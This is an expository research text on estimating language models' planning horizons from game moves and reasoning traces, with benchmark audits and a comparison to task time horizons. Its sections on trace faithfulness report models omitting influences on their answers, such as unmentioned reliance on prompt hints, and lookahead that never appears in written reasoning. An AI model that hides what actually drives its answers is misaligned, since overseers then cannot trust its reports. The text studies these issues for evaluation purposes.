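A planning horizon should be reported with an interval and a description of the test, as in this invented example: "With high reasoning effort and no code execution, the model's moves in races with additions of 1 to 6 and irregular forbidden totals fit a horizon of 7 plies (95% interval 5 to 9), with an *e* of 0.15." The report should also give the model's version, the date, the number of races and samples, the error curve, and the estimated shares of any other types. It should show how much the estimate changes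 under other assumptions about *e* or undecided positions. When the error curve rises steadily without a jump, it is more informative than a single number.

If a model still does well in the longest races, the test can only provide a lower bound. A test that stops at 11 plies can't distinguish a horizon of 11 from a longer one, so the result should be reported as "at least 11 plies". One success isn't enough to support this result, because a random player finds the right move one time in six. If the model answers once in each of 20 independent races at that depth and is right every time, the researcher can be 95% confident that its accuracy there is above 86%. If the model performs no better than chance even in the shortest races, the test provides an upper bound instead, provided that the model passes the comprehension questions and plays correctly when the prompt lists the losing positions.

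## Checking the estimate against the model's written reasoning

An agent's moves show which consequences affect its choice, but not always how it worked them out. For instance, a model that goes for the small prize in Mantovani's race may have searched forward or worked back from 40. To distinguish these methods, researchers need process data, which record what a player does before choosing. Mantovani's decision times are one example. Another is the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, though it may include things that don't affect the move and omit things that do.

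### What bargainers looked at

In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) hid the payoffs to collect data on how people reached their decisions. They used the three-round bargaining game described earlier, in which two people divide about $5 and the sum halves after each rejection. Each round's sum was behind a box on a computer screen. Players could open the boxes as often as they liked, one at a time, and the computer recorded the order and the time spent on each. The sums changed slightly from game to game and players could not take notes, so they had to keep opening the boxes.

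A player who solves this game backward should look at the third sum first, compare it with the second, and then compare the second with the first. Crawford (2006), in *Look-Ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul*, identifies two assumptions behind this prediction. The first, which he calls Occurrence, is that players must have looked at any hidden number their decision depends on. The second, Adjacency, is that players look at two numbers in succession when they compare them. Occurrence is hard to dispute, but Adjacency would fail for a player who memorized all three sums before thinking about them.

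Crawford reports that 10% of untrained players never looked at the third sum and 19% never looked at the second. Players spent 60–75% of their looking time on the first sum and only 5–10% on the third, and they mostly moved from earlier rounds to later ones. Those who looked more often at the later sums made or accepted offers slightly closer to equilibrium, but the correlation was weak.

The equilibrium offer was $1.25. On average, players offered $2.11 to other people and $1.84 to robots that they knew would play perfectly. After instruction in backward induction, they offered the robots $1.22, and their looking came close to the predicted pattern, although nobody had taught them where to look. Replacing people with robots lowered the average offer by 27 cents, and instruction lowered it by another 62 cents. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the departure from equilibrium is due mostly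 to limited computation and partly to fairness. Crawford's (2015) lecture slides, *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, put the split at roughly half and half, but the averages fit the original conclusion better.

Johnson and colleagues found that when trained players bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. An estimate based on those offers alone would understate what the trained players could work out.

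Look-ups can also distinguish between rules that lead to the same decisions. Crawford describes an experiment with 18 matrix games in which two kinds of player would make the same decisions throughout. One kind chooses the best reply to an opponent who plays at random, and the other aims for the largest possible payoff. When the researchers included look-ups, the statistical estimate shifted towards the first kind.

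A researcher could run a similar test on a language-model agent by leaving the forbidden totals out of the prompt and letting the agent query totals one at a time. If the agent never queries 44, its move can't depend on whether 44 is forbidden. The order of the queries would be less informative than it was for people, because every answer stays in the agent's prompt and it doesn't need to query the same total twice.

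### Turning traces into search trees

A researcher can try to recover a model's whole search from its written reasoning trace. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. They chose this game partly because models are less likely to have memorized it than chess or Go.

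The tournament had 27 entrants, with three models entered twice at different levels of reasoning effort. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Thirteen entrants, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not provide full traces. The other 14 entrants produced 9,696 traces. These entrants were versions of DeepSeek R1, V3.1 and V3.2, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, along with Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2025 or earlier.

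GPT-5 read each trace and arranged every move the player had explicitly considered into a tree. If a player wrote that it could take cell (2,4) and that the opponent might answer at (1,3) or (2,2), the tree had one first move with two replies below it. GPT-5 had instructions not to add moves that the trace only implied. A simple program that collected coordinates overcounted the moves, because players also mention cells when they describe the board. It found 18.1 coordinates per trace, while a human reader found 6.3 moves under consideration.

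To check GPT-5's extraction, a person transcribed the trees from 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree had the same maximum depth as the person's in 98.6% of traces and was identical in 75.0%. GPT-5 recovered 97% of the first moves but only 84% of the moves four plies deep. It added spurious moves about as often as it missed real ones, so it did not make the trees systematically too shallow.

The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies across the models, ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate by van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) that people playing the same game look 4 to 6 plies ahead, and further as they gain expertise. Models that searched more tended to win more, and GPT-OSS-120B searched more and won more at high effort than at medium effort. The advantage seemed to come from breadth, the number of first moves a model considered. In a regression with both breadth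 and depth, breadth predicted the win rate (*p* = 0.0025) and depth did not (*p* = 0.82). But depth and breadth rose together, and with so few models the regression could easily miss a real effect of depth.

### Four ways to choose from a tree

A model could write out a deep line and then ignore it. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for getting from a tree to a move. All four use the same formula to score a position, called a heuristic:

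*h* = *w*₀ × (own centre score − opponent's centre score) + Σ *wᵢ* × (*a* × own count of pattern *i* − *b* × opponent's count of pattern *i*)

The centre score is higher for pieces near the middle of the board. The four patterns are two connected pieces, two unconnected pieces, three in a row and four in a row, and they count only where the opponent isn't blocking the line. On the language model's turn, *a* equals a constant *C* and *b* equals 1, and these values swap on the opponent's turn. The fit estimates *C* and the weights *w* from each model's moves.

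The full-tree rule scores the last position of every written line and works backward, taking the highest value where the model moves and the lowest where the opponent moves. The myopic rule scores only the position right after each first move. The discounted rule mixes the two. At a position *s* where the opponent moves, it sets

*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) × *h*(*s*) + γ × the lowest *V* among the written replies,

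and it uses the highest *V* where the model moves. At the end of a written line, *V* equals *h*. With γ at 1 this is the full-tree rule, and with γ at 0 it is the myopic rule. The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores every legal first move. In all four, the probability of a move is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value.

Suppose a trace includes move A with two replies and move B with none. The heuristic scores the position 5 after A, 1 and 4 after the two replies to A, and 3 after B.

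| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-tree | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Myopic | 5 | 3 | 88% |
| No-tree | 5 | 3 | below 88%, because every other legal move also has a chance |

Chen and colleagues fitted the rules to 13 of the 14 entrants, leaving out Llama-3.3-70B because it had fewer than 20 usable turns. The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13. Of the turns where only one of these two rules was right, the myopic rule was right on 1,236 and the full-tree rule on 512. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. Both rules did better than the no-tree rule, so the list of first moves in a trace helps predict the choice. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic rule.

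Chen and colleagues also ran a recovery test. They used each model's own trees to simulate players that followed the full-tree rule and players that followed the myopic rule. The fit identified both correctly for 12 of the 13 models, all but Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had the least data. They then replaced the four patterns with 14 more general counts of pieces in each line of four cells. The myopic rule still fitted better for every model, but γ was no longer close to zero for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort (0.21), DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking (0.23) and GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort (0.44). The paper's claim that the models ignore deeper positions entirely is therefore too strong for these three.

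### Removing parts of the trace

A good prediction doesn't show that the trace causes the move, so Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by the first move it discussed and the depth of the moves it mentioned. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, gave the rest back to the model that wrote them as its own reasoning, and had it answer without reasoning further.

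| Text removed | How often the move changed, in the three models |
| --- | --- |
| Final decision only | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% |
| Final decision and everything about the most-discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0% and 0.4% |
| As in the second row, but with paragraphs that mention only first moves restored | 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5% |
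| As in the fourth row, but with paragraphs that mention only replies also restored | 3.7%, 2.1% and 2.4% |

The models' written reasoning about the chosen move clearly mattered. But once the paragraphs about first moves were restored, also restoring those about replies made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that shallow evaluation determines the choice.

This experiment can miss the influence of a deep search. A model often ends its analysis of a move with a verdict, such as that the move looks strong, and the paragraph containing the verdict may mention only the first move. Suppose a model searches four plies, finds a forced win and writes such a verdict. If a researcher deletes the four-ply line but restores the verdict, the model will probably repeat its move, even though the deep search was the reason for it. A better test would cut the trace before the verdict and have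 the model continue from there.

### Other reasons the moves could look myopic

The myopic rule doesn't correspond to a planning horizon of one ply. If the opponent has three in a row with the fourth cell free, the heuristic lowers the position's value without searching any replies, so a model that avoids such positions is taking the opponent's next move into account. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often. As with averaging over random play in the race game, a good valuation rule can replace a ply or two of lookahead.

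The written trees are also uneven. In the 140 hand-transcribed traces, the reader found 800 first moves and only 186 replies, so at least three-quarters of the first moves had no written reply. The full-tree rule therefore compares positions after the model's own move with positions where the opponent has added a piece. A move can get a lower value because the model examined it more carefully. The constant *C* corrects for this only partly, and the recovery test can't reveal the problem because its simulated players chose by the full-tree rule. A model that used its deeper lines in some other way might still look myopic.

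The comparison with people is indirect because van Opheusden and colleagues inferred human search from moves, using a model of how people choose, whereas Chen and colleagues counted what the language models wrote. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Transcripts of people thinking aloud, like those Gneezy and colleagues collected for the race game, would be closer to a language model's written reasoning, and might make people's search look shallower too.

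It's also unclear whether the result extends to other games or newer models. A four-in-a-row position has visible threats, so scoring it without lookahead works fairly well. A total of 29 in a race has no such features, so a player who scores positions only by how they look would have no reason to prefer it. If a model reliably finds 29 in a race with irregular forbidden totals, the myopic rule can't explain why. Qwen3-Max was also the only closed model in the analysis, and the others might use deeper lines differently.

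### Why length is a poor measure

*Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used a much weaker measure, defining planning depth as the number of steps a model generated per move. In Ô Ăn Quan, a Vietnamese game, players spread tokens around a board and capture them. Llama-3.2-3B mostly stayed below 100 steps, Llama-3.1-8B reached about 150, and Llama-3.3-70B sometimes exceeded 250.

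These counts can't be plies of lookahead, because the games lasted at most 25 rounds with one move per player in each, so there were never more than 50 plies left. The count is also a weak indicator of playing strength here, since the 70B model won 40% of its games against the 8B model and lost 38%.

Nguyen and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the reasoning as short-term or long-term. It labelled 65% of the 70B model's reasoning as long-term, compared with 23% for the 3B model. Reasoning can get the long-term label for mentioning long-term goals, even if the model hasn't worked out a single reply to its move.

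### Whether traces determine answers

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes three properties of a reasoning trace that people often confuse. A trace is sufficient if the answer can be worked out from it, complete if it includes everything in the prompt that is relevant to the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. In the race to 66 with 44 and 52 forbidden, a trace that lists the losing positions 59, 51, 43, 36 and 29 is sufficient for the move from 28 to 29. It is necessary only if altering the list would change the model's move.

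Whether a model needs its trace to answer well depends on the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' traces short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased them. The effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. According to the survey of earlier work in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well, but a model may keep writing long after its answer is fixed. A trace may therefore be more trustworthy in an 11-ply race than in a 3-ply one, where the model could have computed the answer before it starts writing.

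Models also leave out things that influence their answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a result in which models trained to reason mentioned relying on a hint in the prompt less than 20% of the time. A model that follows a remembered rule for the race might also leave it out. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9% for 12 open-weight models, with training method affecting the scores more than model size. It also cites evidence that steps stop affecting the answer after the first 70–85% of a trace. If deep lines tend to come late in a trace, they may have no effect because of their position, regardless of depth.

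*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives two examples from a 3 × 3 board game in which the model's written reasoning is wrong but its move is classed as optimal. In the first, the model counts two O pieces and one empty square when the board has one O and six empty squares. In the second, it plans to force a win and expects the opponent to block on an occupied square. But under the usual rules of tic-tac-toe, the opponent in the second example is about to complete a line on either of the two empty squares. The player to move loses whichever square they choose, so neither move could have counted as a mistake.

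### Lookahead without writing

A network can look ahead without producing any text. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied a network from the chess program Leela that takes the current position and outputs a move. The researchers used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a network into another to see how the output changes. They found evidence that the network represents future moves and that these representations affect its current choice. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to longer plans and alternative moves.

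Other studies train a probe, a small program that predicts something from a network's internal activity. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) did this with an image model that plays a board game by drawing its next move. Probes predicted the opponent's reply and the move after that better from the model's internal activity than from a description of the board that included the correct first move. The model therefore carried information about later moves, although it was trained to draw only its next one.

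A successful probe doesn't establish that the model used the information. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a probe may succeed because the network worked out the consequences, because it encodes general relations in the environment, or because the probe itself learned to reconstruct the answer. The paper also cites Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), who found that language models retain information about correct continuations that they don't use. Patching is stronger evidence than probing because it changes the network's activity and measures the effect on the move. But the chess and image networks are not language models, so they show only that lookahead without written reasoning is possible. That possibility is enough reason for evaluators not to treat a short reasoning trace as proof that a model looked only a few moves ahead.

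### Combining the two estimates

The researcher should fit a horizon to the moves, using the likelihood from the previous section, before anyone reads the model's reasoning traces. Someone who doesn't know which moves the model made should then code the traces, with the final answers removed. For each trace, the coder records how many plies the written lookahead covers, whether that lookahead is correct, and whether the model searched forward, worked backward or cited a rule.

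Written reasoning about a race game needs to be coded differently from reasoning about four-in-a-row. If the model, moving from position 28, writes that 59, 51, 43, 36 and 29 are losing positions, it has covered 11 plies without listing any sequence of moves. An extractor designed for four-in-a-row would probably record one first move and a depth of 1. A sentence such as "always leave a multiple of 7" should be coded as a rule, with no plies of lookahead.

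The next step is to compare traces and moves within the same race, so difficulty stays constant. Suppose the model answers 20 times, and its written lookahead reaches the main prize in 10 of them. If it makes the winning move in 9 of those 10 answers but only 2 of the other 10, the writing probably reflects the calculation behind the move. If it makes the winning move 9 times in each group, it doesn't seem to need the written lookahead.

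With an open-weight model, the researcher can also edit the trace. When the game is at 28, they change 36 to 37 in the model's list of losing positions, delete everything after the changed number, and let the model continue. Counting back from 37 gives 30, so a model that relies on its list should now add 2. If it still moves to 29, it either corrected the mistake, which the new text may show, or reached 29 some other way. As a control, the researcher rewords the same line without changing the number.

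| Horizon from moves | Written lookahead | Likely explanations | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | Long and correct | The model used what it wrote | Change a losing position in the trace |
| Long | Short or absent | Unwritten calculation or a remembered rule | New irregular forbidden totals, with reasoning off |
| Short | Long and correct | The model did not act on its calculation, or has another goal | A choice between the two prizes one ply away |
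| Short | Long, with mistakes | Unreliable calculation | A prompt that lists the losing positions |
| Short | Short | Short lookahead or too little room to reason | Higher reasoning effort and a higher output limit |

The researcher should report the estimate from moves as the planning horizon, because the horizon is defined by what affects the choice. The trace result should appear next to it as evidence of how the model reached that choice. The two estimates should not be averaged. If the moves fit 11 plies and the traces cover three, an average of seven describes neither. When a developer releases only summaries of the reasoning, the absence of deeper lines from a summary is not evidence against a long horizon, so the researcher has to rely on the moves and on changes to the game.

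## Using the games to check a capability evaluation

Suppose an evaluator gives language models 200 delivery-scheduling problems and reports that the highest-scoring model "plans far ahead". The score shows how many schedules the model got right. Whether it also shows planning depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well the test measures what it is meant to measure. Races with known solutions can help check this, because the evaluator controls how far ahead a player has to look.

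If the scheduling problems measure lookahead, scores should agree with other measures of lookahead and fall as the problems require more of it. They shouldn't mainly reflect a model's arithmetic, its memory of solutions or its ability to follow the answer instructions. The table lists tests of these expectations.

| Question | Test | Pass | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does depth matter? | Delay the cost of a bad first choice by more deliveries, without making the schedule longer | Accuracy falls, and it falls later for models with longer horizons in the races | Accuracy stays flat, or falls just as much in control problems with no delayed cost |
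| Do other measures agree? | Compare scores with horizons from races with irregular forbidden totals | Scores and horizons agree among models that are equally good at arithmetic | They agree only because both rise with arithmetic |
| Is it arithmetic? | Supply the plan and ask only for the calculation | Accuracy is high at every depth | Errors are as common as without the plan |
| Is it recall? | Change a rule so that the familiar solution fails | Accuracy hardly changes | Models keep giving the familiar solution |
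| Is it compliance? | Count missing, cut-off and illegal answers separately, and try another answer format | Models keep their order | The order changes, or the gaps disappear |

The depth test only works at depths where some models start to fail. A model that solves every problem produces a flat line, and so does a model that guesses throughout.

An evaluation can easily agree with the games by accident, because models that are better at one kind of problem tend to be better at others. Suppose scheduling scores have a correlation of 0.72 with horizons from the races. If scheduling scores also have a correlation of 0.9 with scores on a plain arithmetic test, and arithmetic scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the horizons, then the correlation between scheduling scores and horizons drops to zero once the evaluator holds arithmetic scores constant.

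*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that language models produce the textbook solutions of well-known games by retrieving and recombining training text, without computing them from the payoffs. One of the four tests Teo proposes is whether a model's behaviour stays the same when the game is paraphrased. As with the disguised versions of Nim, rewording is too weak a test of planning, so the evaluator has to change the game so that it has a different solution.

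### An audit that withdrew its own benchmark

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) describe what went wrong in the first version of their study. In February 2026 they had seven models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash) play 1,855 games. When they later checked the results against the transcripts, they withdrew several of the main findings.

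One of the games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. The first version described a game of random length, and the players knew it could last at most 15 rounds. This game can be solved by backward induction. Nothing follows round 15, so defecting in that round earns more whatever the other player does. A player's choice in round 14 can't change this, so both defect in round 14 too, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. The first version therefore compared the models' cooperation with an equilibrium in which nobody cooperates in any round.

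But the program always ran exactly 15 rounds, and the prompt showed only the number of the current round. Players who don't know when a game will end can't reason back from its end, and cooperating can be an equilibrium for them. Suppose a player believes that another round will follow with probability δ, and that the opponent will cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ) points. Defecting is worth 5 points now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ ≥ 1/2. The corrected version still reports the models' cooperation, which stayed between 89% and 95%, but no longer compares it with backward induction.

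Missing answers also distorted the results. Each answer could use at most 1,024 tokens, including hidden reasoning, and Kimi K2 often ran out before naming a move. The program then recorded a defection, as it did in 1,498 of the model's 1,920 decisions. With these false defections included, cooperation across all models appeared to decline to 76%. A researcher looking for backward induction could have mistaken this decline for players anticipating the end of the game, and the first version credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing".

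In a sealed-bid auction, the program replaced unusable answers with the equilibrium bid. It did so for 88.8% of Kimi K2's bids, so the model looked like an excellent bidder even though it had mostly failed to give usable answers. The first version of the paper used this auction as a control. It reported almost no correlation between results in the auction and in the other games, and concluded that the other games measured more than general strategic skill. Pechon-Elkins and Chun could not reproduce these correlations and withdrew the conclusion.

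They also withdrew a correlation of −0.95 between two of the abilities the games were meant to measure. Counting only valid answers left four models and a correlation of −0.36. Four models are too few for such a test in any case, because two rankings of four will match or reverse perfectly by chance one time in twelve.

### Solving the game the model saw

To avoid using the wrong benchmark, the researcher should save the exact text that each model receives. Someone who hasn't seen the code should then work out from that text who moves when, which moves are legal, the payoff for each outcome and what the players know about how the game ends. A solver finds the equilibrium moves for the game this person describes and, separately, for the game in the code. If the two solutions differ at any position in the test, the researcher should correct the prompt or the code and run the test again.

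In the race to 66 with 44 and 52 forbidden, for example, the winning move from 28 is to 29. If a faulty template drops the rule about 44, the model reads a different game, in which the winning move is to 30. A model that moves to 30 has solved the game it was given, but a scorer who relies on the code will mark it wrong.

The payoffs need the same check. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, each player holds a secret value from 1 to 6 and claims a value at least that high, and the opponent may challenge the claim. The first version took its target, a bluffing rate of 34%, from payoffs that the program did not use. When the researchers solved the game as implemented, they found an equilibrium in which players with a value of 1 or 2 always bluff and the others never do, so the rate among players with values of 1 to 3 is 67%. The first version reported that the models came within 4% of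 its target, but its average included invented moves, which were never bluffs and so lowered the rate. Among valid answers, the bluffing rate varied between 48% and 64% over the course of the game.

If the text leaves open something that affects the solution, such as the length of the game, the researcher should report the moves without an equilibrium benchmark or solve the game under several assumptions about what the players believe. Before collecting data, it is worth running blank answers through the scoring program. If the program returns a cooperation rate instead of reporting that it has no data, it will do the same for blank answers during the test.

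### How models respond to a known ending

When the prompt states the number of rounds, a researcher can check whether a model takes it into account. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses a public goods game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, a player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so a player who contributes one token loses 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 in total. A player who cares only about their own tokens gives nothing in the last round and, by backward induction, nothing in any round.

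The main experiment tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters across 360 combinations of settings. People in the comparison data reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round, whereas the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. Teo then varied the horizon on a smaller set of settings. When the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round instead of a fixed total of ten, the instruction-tuned 32B model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more. Smaller models and models without instruction tuning showed no difference. When the prompt announced the final round, the 32B model still contributed its usual amount at every temperature but one.

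Teo concludes that the largest model recognizes the kind of horizon but does not perform backward induction. The evidence that it does not perform backward induction is weak. Keeping one's tokens in the final round requires no lookahead, so giving them away there may reflect generosity rather than a failure to reason ahead, as may passing at the last move of a centipede game. The neutral prompt that Teo used to compare horizons does not tell the model to maximize its own tokens. The sample prompt for the final round is also contradictory, because it describes a game of ten rounds, lists the results of only two and then says that this is the final round.

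Backward induction would show up as defection before the last round. A player who looks only at the current round may cooperate out of habit until the last round and defect there. A player who looks two rounds ahead also sees that cooperating in the second-to-last round can't get the other player to cooperate in the last, and so defects one round sooner.

The 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* also knew how many rounds they would play. In the ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, and GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. The paper suggests that Gemini 3 Pro and related models have learned the logic of finite games, but if they had applied full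 backward induction, they would have defected from the first round.

Gemini 3 Pro's pattern can also be the best reply to its opponents. In this part of the study, the models played against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. With the same payoffs as in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's game, defecting only in round 10 earns 32 points against tit-for-tat, while defecting from round 9 or cooperating throughout earns 30. A model that looks ten rounds ahead and predicts its opponent correctly therefore plays the same way as one that reaches round 10 and notices only that there is no next round. The leading models also played each game only once against each program, so their individual rates are imprecise.

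In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) included a check on whether models respond to a game's horizon or to how the horizon is described. They told six models either that a prisoner's dilemma would last a fixed number of rounds or that it would continue with a given probability after each round. A continuation probability of zero describes the same game as a fixed length of one round. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

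| Player | One round, fixed | 0% chance of another round | Four rounds, fixed | 75% chance of another round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 21.1% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 100% | 30.5% | 98.7% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0% | 62.5% | 40.6% | 65.9% |
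| People | 10.3% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 37.6% |

With this game's payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 54%. Selfish players who reason correctly should therefore defect in the first three columns and may cooperate in the last. People came fairly close to this pattern, but none of the models did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in all its one-round games when the prompt mentioned a chance of continuing, even though that chance was zero. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always defected, even where cooperation could have earned them a higher payoff. Their defection in the four-round game matches backward induction, but a player with no lookahead would have defected too.

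These results cover one older family of open-weight models, six models from 2024 and early 2025, and a broader group that extends to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. We can't infer from them how later models respond to a known ending.

### The planning horizon and the task time horizon

Evaluators often describe an agent's ability to handle long work by its task time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates this horizon by having skilled people and models attempt the same tasks. Its main figure is the task length, measured by the time people need, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit.

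The difficulty is that there were few long tasks. Most of those behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and it finds that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful.

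An agent can have a long task time horizon and a short planning horizon. Suppose a job has 40 steps that each take a person 12 minutes, or eight hours in total. An agent gets each step right 70% of the time and never thinks about later steps. Without feedback, its chance of completing the job is less than one in a million. If a test shows after each attempt whether the step worked, and the agent can try each step up to five times, it completes the job 91% of the time.

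A race can show the same effect. Winning Mantovani's race to 66 from the start takes ten correct moves. If a program reports after each move whether the opponent is now in a losing position, and lets the agent take back a bad move, the agent can win within 60 attempts without any lookahead.

A task can also take little time but require looking far ahead. Mantovani's students typically spent less than a minute on a move, so a race takes a person only a few minutes, yet seeing that the opening move wins requires looking 19 plies ahead. An hour of human work therefore does not correspond to a fixed number of plies.

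Even human time is an uneven scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the systems barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that benchmark scores may rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are. Two measures that only rank models can agree on which model is better, but they can't show how large a gain on one corresponds to a given gain on the other.

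To find out how the two horizons are related in practice, a researcher would have to measure both for the same models, with the same tools and reasoning settings. A correlation across models wouldn't be enough, since it could reflect general ability. The researcher should also include both tasks that take a person ten minutes and tasks that take eight hours. At each length, some tasks would let the agent check every step, while in others the harm from a bad early choice wouldn't show until the end. If planning horizons matter for work, they should predict success on the tasks with delayed harm, even among models with the same task time horizon, and predict it much less well on tasks where the agent can check each step.

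### What a model can do and what it does by default

A short horizon may reflect how far a model looks ahead with an ordinary prompt, not the furthest it can look. The same is true of people, since Johnson and colleagues' bargainers came close to the equilibrium offer only after they were taught backward induction. Ruling out long-range planning therefore requires testing the furthest the model can look ahead, while predicting how an agent will behave in a product requires testing its default behavior with that product's prompt and settings.

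To estimate both, the evaluator can run the same races several times, starting with the default. In the second run, the prompt states the goal and describes the opponent. The third uses the highest reasoning effort, with enough room for the answer, and the fourth adds advice to work back from the target. If the horizon rises from 3 plies by default to 11 once the prompt states the goal, the model could already look further but was pursuing something else or not trying. If only higher effort extends the horizon, the default allows too little computation. If only the advice helps, the model can carry out backward induction but doesn't think of using it. The evaluator shouldn't list the losing positions, because the test would then measure little more than addition.

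The evaluator can vary the incentives by multiplying all the points by ten, which leaves the solution unchanged, and checking whether the model reasons for longer or finds deeper wins. Changing only one prize is a different test because it can change which move is best.

The effect of wording can differ greatly between models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the bluffing game in three ways, and Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on about 59% of its low values with each. GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8% with the original wording and on 65% to 67% with the other two. An evaluator who used only the original wording would have thought GPT-4o-mini far less inclined to bluff than Haiku. The new versions dropped the word "bluff" and also listed the legal claims in every round, so the researchers can't say which change mattered. In Teo's public goods game, competitive wording made smaller models open with higher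 contributions and larger models with lower ones.

The best result from several versions shows that a model can look at least that far ahead, but it doesn't establish an upper limit, because another prompt might do better. An evaluator who reports that a model can't see 11 plies ahead should also list the prompts, tools and levels of effort they tried.

### From small games to real work

Small games give researchers more control than long realistic tasks and cost less to use. A program can solve a race instantly, and a researcher can change the required depth while keeping the prompt almost the same. Long realistic tasks need human baselines, which are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The timings still wouldn't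 show how many of those hours required thinking ahead.

The most serious objection is that performance in a tidy game may not carry over to messy work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even METR's tasks are too clear-cut. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that show models completing much shorter tasks in practice than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. These data have their own biases because employees choose which tasks to give a model, but a race is certainly more artificial than METR's tasks. Developers can also train models on problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where this is easy, and warns that other tasks may not have sped up. A developer could train a model on thousands of races and extend its horizon there without making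 it better at planning a project.

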